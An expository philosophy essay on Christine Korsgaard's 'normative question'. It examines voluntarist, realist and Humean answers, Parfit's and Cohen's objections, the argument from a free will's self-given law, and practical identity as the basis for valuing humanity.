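# Korsgaard's Normative Question: What Justifies Morality's Claims on a Reflective Agent

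## What the question asks, and why commands and moral facts do not answer it

The normative question is the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's name for the old demand to show what justifies the claims morality makes on us. Korsgaard, who taught for many years at Harvard and works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, made it the subject of her three Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992), which she gave at Clare Hall, Cambridge, on 16 and 17 November 1992. The 1996 book of the same title contains four lectures, a prologue, commentaries by G. A. Cohen, Raymond Geuss, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, and her reply. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) returns to the subject, discussing Kant's two attempts to give morality's basic principle a foundation and his worry about how that principle can be normative for us.

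The 1992 lectures begin by asking why anyone wants a foundation for ethics. Moral standards exist in the sense that people believe in them and are guided by them. We know roughly how children learn them, and why people could hardly live together without some such standards. But this doesn't explain normativity, the authority of a standard to direct what we do or believe rather than just describe it. Most of the time nobody asks where that authority comes from. But morality sometimes requires a person to take on a responsibility she feels unequal to, or even to give up her life, and then she may well ask. She is also the one who has to act, which limits what can count as an answer.

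An explanation of moral practice, for instance, may not answer the normative question even if it is true. Bernard Mandeville, the eighteenth-century satirist, suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line, though he denied meaning that virtue was unreal or worthless. Korsgaard is willing to suppose that this reasonably explains how moral practices came about. But if someone about to sacrifice her heart's desire to duty came to believe it, she would lose her commitment to duty. Some explanations, if true, would therefore settle the question against morality.

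The normative question is also broader than whether morality serves our interest. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, took "Why should I be moral?" to be a misguided request for proof that duty serves our interest. Korsgaard allows self-interest as one possible answer, but even a person who is sure that "it is right" is reason enough to act may want an account of rightness that they could accept without losing that conviction.

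The most troublesome confusion is between the normative question and a question about whether a moral concept applies. Whether I ought to report a friend's fraud may depend on whether the duty of honesty covers this case, and I can settle that by checking the case against the principle. Even if I find that the duty applies, I can still wonder why such duties have any claim on me. The two questions are easy to confuse because of how some philosophers use their terms. Prichard calls an act "obligatory" only if we really have to do it, and Nagel uses "reason" and J. L. Mackie "objective" in the same way. When Prichard asks whether an act is really obligatory, he may be asking the normative question or only whether the concept fits the act. Korsgaard thinks he mistook an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

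Korsgaard's own wording is also somewhat loose. In *History, morality, and the test of reflection* (1996), his commentary in the book, Bernard Williams separates "What justifies the claims that morality makes on us?" from "Is there anything we must do?" The second question is broader, since there are also prudential and aesthetic requirements, and these too can conflict with inclination. Someone could be certain that there are things she must do but doubt that any of them are moral. Williams is unsure whether Korsgaard thinks normativity is already a problem before morality comes into it, and he suspects a Kantian assumption that only the conflict between morality and inclination makes it one. The distinction matters because her examples are mostly moral, while her arguments against realism, if they work, count against independent facts about any kind of requirement.

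On her account, modern philosophers have given four answers, each developed in response to problems with the one before. Voluntarism traces obligation to the command of someone with legitimate authority over us, such as God or a political sovereign. Realism holds that moral claims bind us if they are true, and that they are true if they correctly describe intrinsically normative entities or facts. Reflective endorsement, which she finds in David Hume and in Williams, justifies morality by showing that we approve of our moral nature once we understand it. Kant's appeal to autonomy places the authority of moral laws in the agent's own will, because she gives those laws to herself. Korsgaard defends the appeal to autonomy, which she reaches by working through the problems with the other three answers.

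### Commands

Korsgaard draws the version of voluntarism she discusses from two seventeenth-century philosophers, Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf. Their version does not make right and wrong depend on somebody's whim, which is the usual objection to voluntarism. Both men accepted a scientific picture in which human actions are motions like any others, with no value of their own. They also thought that reason can work out what benefits people and which rules make social life possible, but cannot turn a good idea into a law. Without God, Pufendorf wrote, people might keep moral precepts for their usefulness, as they follow a doctor's prescriptions, but the precepts would not be laws. Lueck, in *Ethics in the Sheep's Shop*, credits the precise form of this distinction between law and counsel to an earlier natural law theorist, Francisco Suárez, who argued that advice, however good, leaves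 the person who receives it free to decide.

Korsgaard gives the example of a philosophy department that requires its students to take logic. The department may have excellent reasons for the rule, but a student at another university who agrees with all of them is still not required to take the course. The department has authority over its own students partly because it can withhold their degrees.

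A student might take a required logic course because she sees the point of studying logic, because she fears losing her degree, or simply because it is required. Korsgaard thinks the last motive is the fitting one. It would be odd for the student to give the merits of logic as her motive, since she would have had to take the course anyway. The sanction gives the department its standing to require courses, but she need not act from fear of it. Hobbes and Pufendorf can likewise hold both that obligation needs a legislator with the power to punish and that a just person does her duty because it is the law.

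Samuel Clarke, a rationalist writing in the early eighteenth century, challenged Hobbes's account of why anyone has to obey the legislator. If our agreement to obey a sovereign binds us, some earlier law must already oblige us to keep agreements. Whatever supports that earlier law will equally support a duty of mutual benevolence, before there is any sovereign. Pufendorf tried to meet the difficulty by requiring a superior to have just cause as well as strength. The superior must have conferred exceptional benefits on us, be able to look after us much better than we can ourselves, or have our consent. But these conditions give us an obligation to obey only if we are already obliged, respectively, to be grateful, to submit to benevolent wisdom, or to keep our word.

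Hobbes can escape the problem by resting God's authority, and then the sovereign's, on irresistible power alone. Korsgaard argues that this has a strange consequence. If I have an obligation only because the sovereign can punish me, and I get away with a crime, then he was not able to punish me, so I had no obligation and did nothing wrong. Any attempt to base authority on a natural force has the same problem. If obligations come from the strength of a person's sympathy, then someone with no sympathy has no obligations to violate.

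The argument is a little hasty, because a Hobbesian could reply that what matters is the sovereign's standing power to punish, which one undetected theft does not cancel, just as one forged transcript does not cancel the logic requirement. This answers the objection from the unpunished crime, but I doubt it helps the Hobbesian much. A gang that controls my town also has a standing power to punish, and its orders give me cause for fear without obliging me to anything. To distinguish the sovereign from the gang, we have to mention his right to rule, which the theory was supposed to explain. Lueck similarly concludes that the voluntarist account makes obligation indistinguishable from coercion. So the dilemma holds even if the unpunished crime is not the best way to introduce it. If we derive authority from power alone, it is no longer authority, and if we derive it from gratitude or contract,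 we presuppose an obligation whose own source we then have to find.

### Moral facts

Clarke concluded that we should stop trying to derive obligation from something else. He held that it is a fact about certain actions that they are fit to be done. Prichard later gave the neatest argument for this position. If you ask why you should be moral, I can answer that it is your duty, which assumes what you were asking about, or that it will make you happy, which is not the reason you should do it. Prichard thought that nobody should ask the question, because it has only circular or irrelevant answers.

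Korsgaard thinks moral realism is metaphysical in the sense that Kant criticised. If I say that I must do what is right because God commands it, you can ask why I must do what God commands, and you can question my next answer in the same way. To end the questioning, I need an answer about which it is impossible, unnecessary or incoherent to ask why again. Kant called the search for such an answer the search for the unconditioned. The realist sees that he needs one and immediately concludes that he has found it in actions that are obligatory in themselves.

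She compares this with the cosmological argument for the existence of God. According to that argument, anything that might not have existed needs something else to explain it, and the chain of explanations has to end somewhere, so there must be a necessary being, God. She takes two objections from Hume. First, for all the argument shows, the necessary being could be matter or the universe, so the theologian has placed the necessity where he wanted to find it. Second, the argument cannot start unless one already assumes that whatever exists in some sense had to exist. Likewise, the realist places necessity in the traditional moral duties, and he has to assume that there is something we must do. Someone who raises the normative question is in doubt about both points.

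The comparison is fair to a realist who infers that duties exist from the need to stop the regress. It is less fair to a realist who never makes that inference because he starts from particular duties and finds them more certain than any argument against them. Clarke and Price seem closer to the second kind. Korsgaard herself says that they could not prove that obligation was real and put their efforts into rebutting sceptics.

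Korsgaard thinks people hold on to realism partly because they confuse two views. Procedural realism is only the view that there are right and wrong ways to answer moral questions. Its opposite is a kind of nihilism on which it does not matter what anyone does. Substantive realism is the further view that moral questions have answers because there are moral facts, independent of our ways of answering, which good reasoning tracks. One can reject substantive realism and still believe that there are moral truths.

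Her example is the relation of means to ends. Nearly everyone agrees that if an action is a means to my end, I have a reason to do it, and very few people think that this calls for some special entity in the universe. Kant's explanation goes through the will:

1. To will an end, as opposed to wishing for it, is to set oneself to be its cause.
2. To set oneself to be its cause is to set oneself to take the available means.
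3. So a will that has an end is subject to a principle of taking the means, and applying that principle tells me what I have reason to do.

The procedure leads to an answer that is correct because it results from that procedure. Kant thought that moral principles could similarly be shown to rest on the nature of the will.

Mackie argued that objective values are too queer to exist, because a demand to pursue them would somehow have to be built into them and we would need a special faculty to detect them. Korsgaard objects that such values would not help answer the normative question, though she does not think Mackie's argument proves there are none. If morality requires you to face death rather than do a certain action, you may want to know whether this terrible claim on you is justified. The realist can reply that it is, because it is true that you ought to refuse. Unless he thinks we simply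 see our duties, he can also repeat the reasons, such as that refusing fosters social life or follows from some principle. But this only establishes again that morality requires you to refuse, which you did not doubt. You doubted whether moral requirements have authority over you. As Lueck recounts, the voluntarist Jean Barbeyrac had made a related argument against the rationalists, that recognising something as good is distinct from being bound to do it.

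Korsgaard argues that realism only expresses confidence. Clarke wrote that only "the extremest stupidity of mind" or some corruption of character could make anyone doubt such plain truths. Nagel is more careful in *The View from Nowhere*. Without positing Platonic entities, he asks whether the reasons we seem to have, such as the reason pain gives us to change our situation, are what they appear to be, and he accepts that they are once the sceptic's arguments have failed. Yet he too finds his claim self-evident, and admits to being "somewhat handicapped" by this. Korsgaard argues that we believe in objective values because we are confident that we have obligations, so the values cannot support that confidence, and the normative question arises only when we have lost it.

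Some of Korsgaard's evidence is weaker than it looks. Nagel's remark about self-evidence concerned the narrower claim that pain gives a reason to everyone, not just to the sufferer. She notes this, and adds that he says much the same about whether reasons exist at all. The source of the doubt matters more, and she allows that it can be philosophy as well as life. Someone persuaded by realism might reasonably say that if Mackie's argument shook their confidence, a good rebuttal removes the cause and entitles them to be confident again. Korsgaard uses a rebuttal of this kind herself. Some sceptics argue that we need no moral facts because upbringing explains our moral beliefs. She replies that the same reasoning would do away with reasons for belief, and so with any reason to believe the argument. This reply somewhat helps a reader whom the sceptic had troubled, but it does much less for the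 person facing death, who may never have heard of the sceptic.

### Parfit's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Normativity* (2006), defends realism by asking what this person wants to know. He already believes that morality requires him to face death, so that cannot be his question. He might be asking whether facing death would be good for him. Truths about his well-being would then answer his question, even if he disliked the answer, but Korsgaard would say that he could still ask whether a prudential requirement was really normative. He might instead be asking whether he is glad to have moral motives, but that question is too weak for someone who wants to know what he must do. Parfit thinks the best reading is that he is asking whether he has most reason, or overwhelming reason, to face death. If there are truths about reasons, as realists believe, one of them answers his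 question.

Parfit says that it has no force to ask why one should do what one has most reason to do. Explanations often have to end in a brute fact, but he thinks justifications can end in a normative truth that could not have been false. If suffering is bad, in the sense that we have reason to relieve it, then someone who is trying to relieve suffering has a complete justification for what he is doing. Why suffering is bad is a further philosophical question about practical reasons, and nobody has to settle it to know what to do. Korsgaard accuses realists of ending the regress by fiat, and Parfit replies that the accusation applies to her, since realists believe that certain things are normative, while she holds that we make them so by willing.

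Parfit also thinks that Korsgaard replaces normativity with motivation that we cannot escape. "I must keep my promise" can mean that morality or reason requires it, or that I am incapable of letting the other person down. Williams offered a way to tell these apart. If I break the promise, I can still say that I was required to keep it, but I have to take back the claim that I was incapable of breaking it. Only the requirement is normative; a kleptomaniac who cannot help stealing has no duty to steal. Parfit cites a passage in the 1996 book that describes the moral sceptic as someone who thinks we will stop caring about morality once we see what is behind it.

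That passage suits Parfit's reading, but the 1992 lectures fit it badly. In them, Korsgaard says that people mistake several questions for the normative question, including whether an obligation provides an adequate motive. She also objects to Hobbes that no natural force, including the force of our own desires, amounts to authority. Parfit himself grants that she would probably not call psychological necessity normative.

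Parfit and Korsgaard fundamentally disagree about what an answer has to do. For Parfit, an answer is a truth about what the person has most reason to do, and a rational person responds to it. He doesn't think it is an objection to realism that some people remain unconvinced there are such truths. For Korsgaard, an answer has to settle the matter for someone who is deliberating, and she thinks knowledge cannot do this by itself because the person still has to apply it. In a 1997 essay on instrumental reason, which Parfit quotes, she develops this into a separate regress argument. If the principle that connects a rational agent to independent facts about reasons is itself another independent fact, then something has to connect her to that fact as well.

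Parfit is surely right that "Have I any reason to do what I have most reason to do?" answers itself. Whether this helps the deliberator depends on what gives "most reason" its special standing, since chess and etiquette also have rules about what one must do. McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, argues that realists who hope to avoid metaphysical explanations still have to say what sets the correct normative system apart from such standards. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing the normative facts does not settle deliberation, and that several attempts to close the gap only raise the same problem again. This supports Korsgaard's worry but not her remedy, since he thinks the only people who escape the problem are non-cognitivists for whom asking what I ought to do just is asking what to do.

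Parfit's defence is also conditional. He allows that there may be no irreducibly normative truths, in which case an account like Korsgaard's may be the best we could hope to defend. Korsgaard has not shown that realism is false, and if it is true, it may well supply the justification she says it cannot. But she has shown that it is a poor answer to someone who has come to doubt whether there is anything she must do, since that person doubts the condition on which Parfit's answer rests. FitzPatrick (2005), who develops a realist response of his own, applies Korsgaard's demand to her own method in *The practical turn in ethical theory*, examining whether it can deliver a principle with the binding force she finds missing in realism.

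At the end of the first lecture, Korsgaard returns to confidence. She asks the realists why, if confidence can support a metaphysics that is supposed to support morality's claims, it cannot support those claims directly.

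## From approving of our nature to giving ourselves laws

The method of reflective endorsement answers a worry raised by accounts like Mandeville's, that we might stop feeling bound by morality once we knew where it came from. Korsgaard finds this method among philosophers who reject realism and trace morality to human nature. They cannot ask whether our moral sentiments match independent facts, so they ask whether it is good for us to have them.

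### Hume and the sensible knave

David Hume held that a trait is a virtue because we approve of it when we consider it from a general point of view. To take this view, we set aside our own interests, sympathise with the people around the person we are judging, and consider the trait's usual effects rather than its effects in a particular case. The traits we approve of are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. At the end of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume asks whether anyone who cares about her own happiness has reason to acquire them. Most are easy to defend. Even benevolence contributes to her happiness, since benevolent feelings are pleasant and make other people like her.

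Justice is harder to defend because of a character Hume calls the sensible knave, who cheats only when it will profit him and do no real damage to the system of justice. Hume answers that the knave loses his peace of mind and any satisfaction in reviewing his own conduct. This looks circular, since only someone who already valued integrity would miss it. Korsgaard thinks Hume's theory of sympathy avoids the circularity. On this theory, we come to share other people's feelings, especially their feelings about us. The knave knows that people would hate him if they found out, so unless he is very hardened he will come to dislike himself, whatever he thinks of the case for justice.

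Hume argues that it is in our interest to be people who practise virtue for its own sake, so morality and self-interest agree. Prichard would object that self-interest is the wrong reason to be just, but Hume is not recommending particular just acts as profitable.

A realist can still object that morality's authority is only derived from self-interest. Korsgaard finds an answer in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, although he never states it as a theory. If a faculty tells us what to believe or approve of, its verdicts have authority if it approves of its own workings when applied to itself. On Hume's view, the understanding fails this test because a belief is a lively idea, and the idea becomes less lively the longer we reason about whether our reasoning is reliable. The moral sense passes because when we learn that moral approval comes from sympathy, we approve of sympathy as well,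 and our moral feelings grow stronger.

Self-approval alone does little to justify a moral sense, since one that approved of malice could presumably approve of its own malicious origins. Hume's argument also needs a point that Korsgaard takes from his predecessor Francis Hutcheson. We can judge the moral sense from its own point of view, from that of benevolence, or from that of self-interest, but nothing counts as good or bad outside these points of view. If morality satisfies all of them, no intelligible challenge to it remains.

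### Williams and human flourishing

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams reaches a similar kind of justification by contrasting ethics with science. Scientists could come to agree because they are all converging on how the world is. Even aliens who could not see colours might share our concept of a wavelength, and that concept helps explain why seeing colours is a way of learning about the world. Williams does not think that ethical agreement could be explained this way. In Korsgaard's illustration, a knight believes that he will be dishonoured unless he fights a man who has insulted him. On Williams's view, honour is part of the social world the knight lives in, so we should not treat his belief as a poor attempt to find out what is morally right.

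We can still ask whether that world is a good place for human beings to live, and Williams suggests that psychology and the social sciences could help us answer. If people flourish when they live by certain values, that justifies the values. If they don't, they may stop using the concepts without deciding that their old judgments were false. Korsgaard gives the example of "masculine" and "feminine". People who reject these ideals would rather we didn't talk that way, because the ideals stunt those who try to live up to them. They aren't arguing that aggressiveness is really feminine. Hume thought he was describing sentiments rooted in human nature everywhere, whereas Williams expects values to differ between cultures and, on Korsgaard's reading, uses reflection to choose among them.

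### The lawyer and the will

Korsgaard accepts much of this, but she thinks Hume and Williams stop reflecting too soon. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died, leaving his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a more recent will among his papers, made without her help but valid, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could easily suppress the new will.

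The lawyer has read Hume's *Treatise* and believes it. She knows that she would disapprove of herself for suppressing the will, and that this is because her feelings respond to the general tendency of unjust acts to bring down the system of justice. But this act would not harm the system and would pay for research. Once she sees that her disapproval depends on effects this act will not have, she may well set it aside and do what is useful. She would then be a utilitarian, as Jeremy Bentham became after reading the same book.

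Hume can predict that she will feel terrible, and her self-hatred may even stop her. But then she would be giving in to a feeling that she considers groundless and would get rid of if she could. The feeling would have power over her but no authority, which was also the problem with Hobbes's sovereign.

Korsgaard admits that the problem comes most directly from Hume's reliance on general rules. A Humean might add that the lawyer has good reason to be someone who never makes such exceptions, since nobody would trust a lawyer who did. I think this is right about her character, but it does not settle what she should do with the will in front of her, because she can be glad to have the disposition and still wonder whether to act on it this time.

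The lawyer can't settle for usefulness either. As a Humean, she does not believe that usefulness is a reason in itself. She only finds that it moves her, as disapproval did before, and she can question that inclination too. Korsgaard concludes that if reflective approval gives our dispositions their authority, our particular motives need the same approval. Hume and Williams use reflective endorsement as a philosophical exercise for assessing morality, but on Korsgaard's reading of Kant, moral agents apply it to each of their motives when they decide what to do.

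Williams has doubts about giving reflection this role. In *History, morality, and the test of reflection*, he allows that asking whether morality can survive reflection is one way to approach its justification, but he thinks the two questions are equivalent only on further assumptions. *The Predicament of Temporality* (Bagnoli 2025) reconstructs the more general case he had made against Kant and Nagel in his 1985 book. When I step back from a belief to ask whether it is true, I still want the truth, as I did before. But a person making a decision has particular desires and concerns, and limited time. If she steps back from all of them, she is no longer an agent with a decision to make, and any reasons she finds from there may have no force for her when she has to act. Moore describes a related limit in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*. For Williams, philosophy can help people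 understand themselves if their moral reasoning already has guidance from elsewhere, but it cannot provide a theory to guide that reasoning.

Korsgaard can reply that the lawyer doesn't have to step back from everything at once. She can question one impulse while relying on the other things she cares about. Bagnoli also points out that Korsgaard borrows Williams's distinction between practical and theoretical deliberation and uses it against realists. But Korsgaard's reply is harder to sustain once she adopts Kant's account of freedom, which places all of a person's desires outside her will.

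### The law of a free will

In her third lecture, Korsgaard argues roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can turn their attention to their own desires. This gives a person some distance from an impulse, so that it no longer settles what she will do.
2. She therefore needs a reason to act. To decide that a desire is a reason is to endorse it on reflection.
3. When she decides, she has to regard her will as free, which means that nothing outside it determines her choice. Even her own desires count as outside it.
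4. A will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. Alternatively, a will has to act for reasons, and reasons come from principles. Either way, it needs a law.
5. If anything outside the will imposed that law, the will would not be free, so it must give the law to itself. Nothing determines what the law must be. It only has to be a law.
6. The categorical imperative requires her to act only on maxims (principles stating what she will do and for what end) that she can will to be laws. This is the same condition, so the categorical imperative is the law of a free will.

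The fourth step seems the weakest. A falling stone obeys a law in the sense that it behaves regularly, but this does not show that a person who causes something must have adopted a rule. The version about reasons avoids this problem but raises others. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the unreflective self does. He also asks why, if it does decide, it must look for general or law-like reasons.

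Korsgaard answers the first question by saying that we cannot avoid choosing, since even choosing not to act is a choice. Her *Reply* to the book's commentators (Korsgaard 1996) begins with the second question. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, traces her later argument against "particularistic willing" back to this reply. Suppose that someone endorses one desire, here and now, without treating it as a desire of any general kind. She can't have a policy of following her strongest desire, because that would already be a general principle. So she has to identify completely with each impulse as it comes, and nothing distinguishes her from her impulses. In a passage that Smith (2005) quotes in *Willing and Normativity*, Korsgaard calls such a person "a mere conglomeration" of impulses and concludes that she has no will.

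Against this, the critical notice uses a case from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother decides that the reasons favour giving her child up for adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She can recognise that other mothers have this kind of desire without wanting them to act on it, or wanting to act on a similar desire herself in future. It is hard to believe that she has no will. Korsgaard could say that the mother is still treating "this is my child" as a reason, which would count again in exactly similar circumstances. But we may be reading that principle into her decision, and Korsgaard needs the mother herself to have willed it.

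### Testing the form of a maxim

Korsgaard illustrates the test with an example from Plato. If I keep my own weapon because I want it, my maxim is good. If I refuse to return your weapon because I want it, my maxim is bad. If I refuse to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, my maxim is good again. Whether a maxim is good depends on how the act and the purpose fit together, since the first two maxims have the same purpose and the last two have the same act.

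Korsgaard calls the way a maxim's act and purpose fit together its form, an idea she borrows from Aristotle. A house has the form of a house when its walls and roof fit together to keep out the weather. A maxim has good form when its act and purpose fit together so that we can will it as a law. She allows that realism is true in a sense, because a good maxim's authority comes from its own structure. But we discover that authority by asking whether we can will the maxim as a law, not by perceiving a fact.

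The test rules out less than the weapon example suggests. If everyone kept borrowed things whenever they wanted them, people would stop lending, so I could hardly will my maxim as a law for everyone. But an egoist, whose law covers only her own interests, could adopt the maxim as long as it served them. Korsgaard accepts this. Any law is universal, but the argument from freedom does not establish whom or what the law must cover. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment will behave like a wanton, Frankfurt's term for a creature that does not care which of its desires move it. She is not strictly a wanton, though, because she has adopted the principle of treating every desire as a reason.

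Korsgaard therefore distinguishes the categorical imperative from the moral law, which Kant did not do. The moral law allows only maxims on which all rational beings could agree to act together. Her argument so far establishes the categorical imperative but not the moral law, because the egoist and the person who acts like a wanton have laws too. Which law someone gives herself depends on how she thinks of herself. As Bagnoli recounts, Williams had already asked why a rational agent should think of herself as a legislator and citizen in a republic of such agents. Korsgaard agrees that answering this question takes a further argument.

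### Repealing one's own law

Korsgaard also says that voluntarism is true after all. Obligation does come from a legislator, but the legislator is our own mind and will, whose authority does not need to be established. When we reflect, we cannot help thinking that we ought to do what we conclude we have reason to do, and we punish ourselves with guilt and regret if we don't.

In his commentary *Reason, humanity, and the moral law* (1996), G. A. Cohen raises a difficulty about making laws for oneself. If I make a law, it seems to bind me, because I can't deny its force without contradicting my own will. But it also seems not to bind me, because I can change it whenever I like. Cohen finds both arguments in Hobbes. They cannot both be valid, since they reach contradictory conclusions from the same premise, but he thinks each may contain some truth.

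A law can bind even those who have the power to repeal it. A club that can change its rules at next week's meeting is still bound by them this week. But a person tempted to break her own law can repeal it on the spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes a similar puzzle, in which owing something to oneself seems to imply the power to release oneself from the duty.

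Cohen's solution, quoted in O'Shea's *A Law of One's Own*, is that "it is reason as such that is sovereign over us". On this view, reason gives the law a stability it would otherwise lack. Korsgaard cannot give this answer as readily, because she lets the content of a person's law depend on how that person thinks of herself.

Korsgaard's argument that willing has to be general gives her a different reply. If I repealed my law every time an impulse went against it, I would have no will with which to make or repeal laws. So I can change my mind, but only for a reason that applies beyond the present case. This rules out repealing a law on a whim, but egoists could still drop laws that no longer serve their interests.

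O'Shea objects that if standards for what laws to make already exist, making the laws seems redundant, and if no standards exist, making them seems arbitrary. Korsgaard looks for the standards in the nature of willing itself. This may explain why we need some law, but it does not yet show which one.

Reath (1994), in *Legislating the Moral Law*, doubts that even Kant meant our legislating the moral law to explain why it binds us. Discussing Rousseau, he says that if someone seriously asks why she should comply with a law, telling her that she helped make it won't be enough. She will want to know what made it a good law to enact. Similarly, if Korsgaard's lawyer wonders why she should respect the nephew's will, it would not help much to hear that she had told herself to.

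### What Korsgaard revises

In her 2024 paper on Kant, Korsgaard reconsiders what the argument from freedom still has to prove. Kant thought the categorical imperative needed a further justification, which he called a deduction, because he could not see how pure reason could motivate us. He did not see this problem with hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise", because he thought the desire for the end supplied the motive.

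Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake because, as in her 1992 lectures, she holds that the reason to take the means comes from willing the end, not from wanting it. If health were a duty, I would have a reason to exercise even if I did not want to be healthy. The requirement to take the means to the ends we will applies to every rational being, whatever she wants.

Korsgaard concludes that neither the requirement to take the means to one's ends nor the requirement to follow a law one has chosen holds without the other. To act is to make oneself the cause of something. Taking the means makes an action effective, and following a law one has chosen makes the action's effects one's own. On this view, known as Kantian constitutivism, both requirements are part of what it is to act, so the categorical imperative needs no special deduction.

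We may still doubt whether we are really active, but Korsgaard argues that this doubt cannot guide a decision. She imagines someone who knows that a device in her brain is programming all her thoughts for the day. Whether she decides to work or rebels and goes shopping, she may suspect that the device made her decide that. She can never work out what to do by trying to outguess the device, so she has to decide as if she were free.

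The paper also distinguishes two senses in which a principle can be a universal law. Either everyone could act on it, which makes acting on it permissible, or everyone must act on it, because failing to do so is impermissible. In Plato's example, everyone may keep their own weapons, but nobody has to.

These changes help against someone who accepts means-end reasoning but demands special proof that she must be autonomous. They do little against the egoist, who can say she has chosen her own law. Korsgaard says Kant still needed to prove the connection between autonomy and morality, by showing that the principles we ought to treat as laws are those we would regard as laws for anyone in our circumstances. On her reading, the later Kant held that nobody can autonomously will a principle that puts self-love above morality, and that choosing one must therefore be partly the effect of outside influences.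 An egoist who has thought carefully about her law will want to know why such influences must partly explain her choice but not the moral person's.

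## Practical identity and the value of humanity

The argument from freedom shows that a person needs some law of her own, but not which one. To settle this, Korsgaard looks at what deciding is like for the person who decides. To that person, it seems as if she is something over and above all her desires and chooses which one to act on, even if an observer might say that the strongest desire won. So she regards the principle behind her choice as an expression of herself. Korsgaard concludes that people who reflect need some conception of who they are, and that this conception determines which law they follow, though she doesn't take this experience to prove that there is a separate metaphysical self. Someone who thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests will be an egoist. Others may think of themselves as members of a family or a nation, or as citizens of what Kant called the Kingdom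 of Ends, the republic of all rational beings.

Korsgaard calls this conception a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Most people have a jumble of them. The same woman may be a friend, a Catholic and a psychiatrist, and each gives her reasons to do some things and obligations not to do others.

Korsgaard finds this connection between identity and obligation in ordinary speech. "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" needs no "ought", because the role already includes the requirement. A century ago, one European could tell another to act like a Christian, and people still urge men to be brave by saying "Be a man!" Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" speaks as if there were two selves, one who acts and one she has to live with and must not fail.

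On this account, I have a reason when I endorse an impulse on reflection, and an obligation when I must reject an impulse because acting on it would make me lose my identity. A psychiatrist who gossips about a patient can no longer think of herself as the kind of psychiatrist she values being. An obligation is unconditional when it rests on an identity so fundamental that the person would rather die than lose it. For Korsgaard, losing such an identity means being "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". Korsgaard can therefore tell people whom morality requires to face death that staying alive may not save what they value in themselves.

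### Does wrongdoing threaten our identity?

In the 1996 book, Korsgaard says that every obligation is a reaction to a threat to our identity. Cohen calls this a huge exaggeration in a passage that Downing quotes in *A Sellarsian 'Self' & Kantian Sources of Obligations*. He says he could give nothing to the distant dying people who trouble his conscience and still be himself in every sense that matters. He would feel bad, and might think such selfishness typical of him. He might be more likely to lose his grip on himself if he suddenly became very generous. Korsgaard had already allowed that an identity can survive some wrongdoing that contradicts it, but Cohen is saying that much of what he regards as wrong doesn't challenge his identity at all.

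Downing replies that Cohen's annoyance with himself shows that, on reflection, he does not identify with his selfishness, however typical it is. That seems right, because a practical identity is a description under which someone values himself rather than a summary of his habits. But Cohen can disapprove of his selfishness without being in danger of losing his identity. He will probably value his life and work the next morning as he did before.

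Korsgaard could say that an obligation is weaker when less of a person's identity is at stake. But then Cohen would have only a weak duty to the dying if helping strangers mattered little to how he valued himself, and complacent people would have fewer duties than scrupulous ones.

Nagel's third question to Korsgaard is how the reflective self determines what its reasons are. Her answer is practical identity, but a realist like Nagel may doubt that this is the right ground for a duty to someone else. If my friend Susan is in trouble, I should help her because she is in trouble, and helping her for the sake of my self-image would be rather self-absorbed.

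Korsgaard uses the same example in her *Reply*, quoted in Velleman's *Self to Self* (2020), where she writes that Susan's trouble gives someone a reason to act when it is seen "from the perspective of Susan's friend". So I can think entirely about Susan while I help her, and my identity as her friend explains why her trouble is a reason for me. This answers the charge of self-absorption. But the reason still seems to depend on my valuing myself as her friend, and some duties to other people should survive a change in what I value about myself. To explain such duties, Korsgaard needs an identity that nobody can give up.

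### From some identity to humanity

People in different societies have understood themselves in different ways. Korsgaard gives the examples of sin, dishonour and moral wrongness, each of which represents something a person cannot do without being diminished. Someone who thinks in terms of sin identifies with their soul, which exists in the eyes of God, while someone who thinks in terms of dishonour identifies with their reputation in a small social world. Moral wrongness as we now understand it belongs to the Enlightenment, when people came to identify themselves by their relation to humanity. Korsgaard accepts that people did not always see themselves this way, so her argument up to this point establishes that they have obligations, but not that they have moral ones.

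A person's identities don't necessarily correct each other. Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, discusses the French philosopher Vincent Descombes's example of a Nazi who is also the rector of a university and believes that he should serve the party in both roles. Descombes thinks this is a rational mistake, since a rector's job is to promote education and research. But the two roles don't determine which should come first, and as Brown points out, another Nazi could understand that he was a bad rector and decide that being a good Nazi was more important.

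Korsgaard begins her solution with the communitarian argument that people need to see themselves as members of particular communities. Communitarians who argue this are making a claim about what all human beings need, and they think it matters that people get it. They are already treating their identity as human beings, animals that need to live in community, as a source of reasons. Their particular ties will keep authority over them only if they can also endorse this more basic identity.

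Korsgaard then gives the argument in a general form:

1. Human beings are reflective, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. A person can have reasons only if some conception of her practical identity is normative for her.
3. She needs such a conception because she is human. She did not choose to be this kind of animal, and she cannot stop being one.
4. Once she sees this, she can ask whether it really matters if human beings live up to their practical identities. If she says no, she has no reason to live up to any of hers, and so no reason to do anything.
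5. So if she is to act at all, she must value her own humanity, which is the source of her reasons.

Korsgaard concludes that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true". She argues that we take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. She presents this as a new version of an argument she finds in Kant.

Philosophers call this a transcendental argument, and Stern (2011) discusses it as an example in *The Value of Humanity*. It starts from a claim that nearly everyone accepts, that some things are worth doing, and works back to what else we must accept if that claim is true. If it succeeds, people who pursue their own projects while denying that humanity has any value are inconsistent. The title of Gibbard's (1999) review of the lectures, *Morality as consistency in living*, describes well what the argument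 is meant to achieve.

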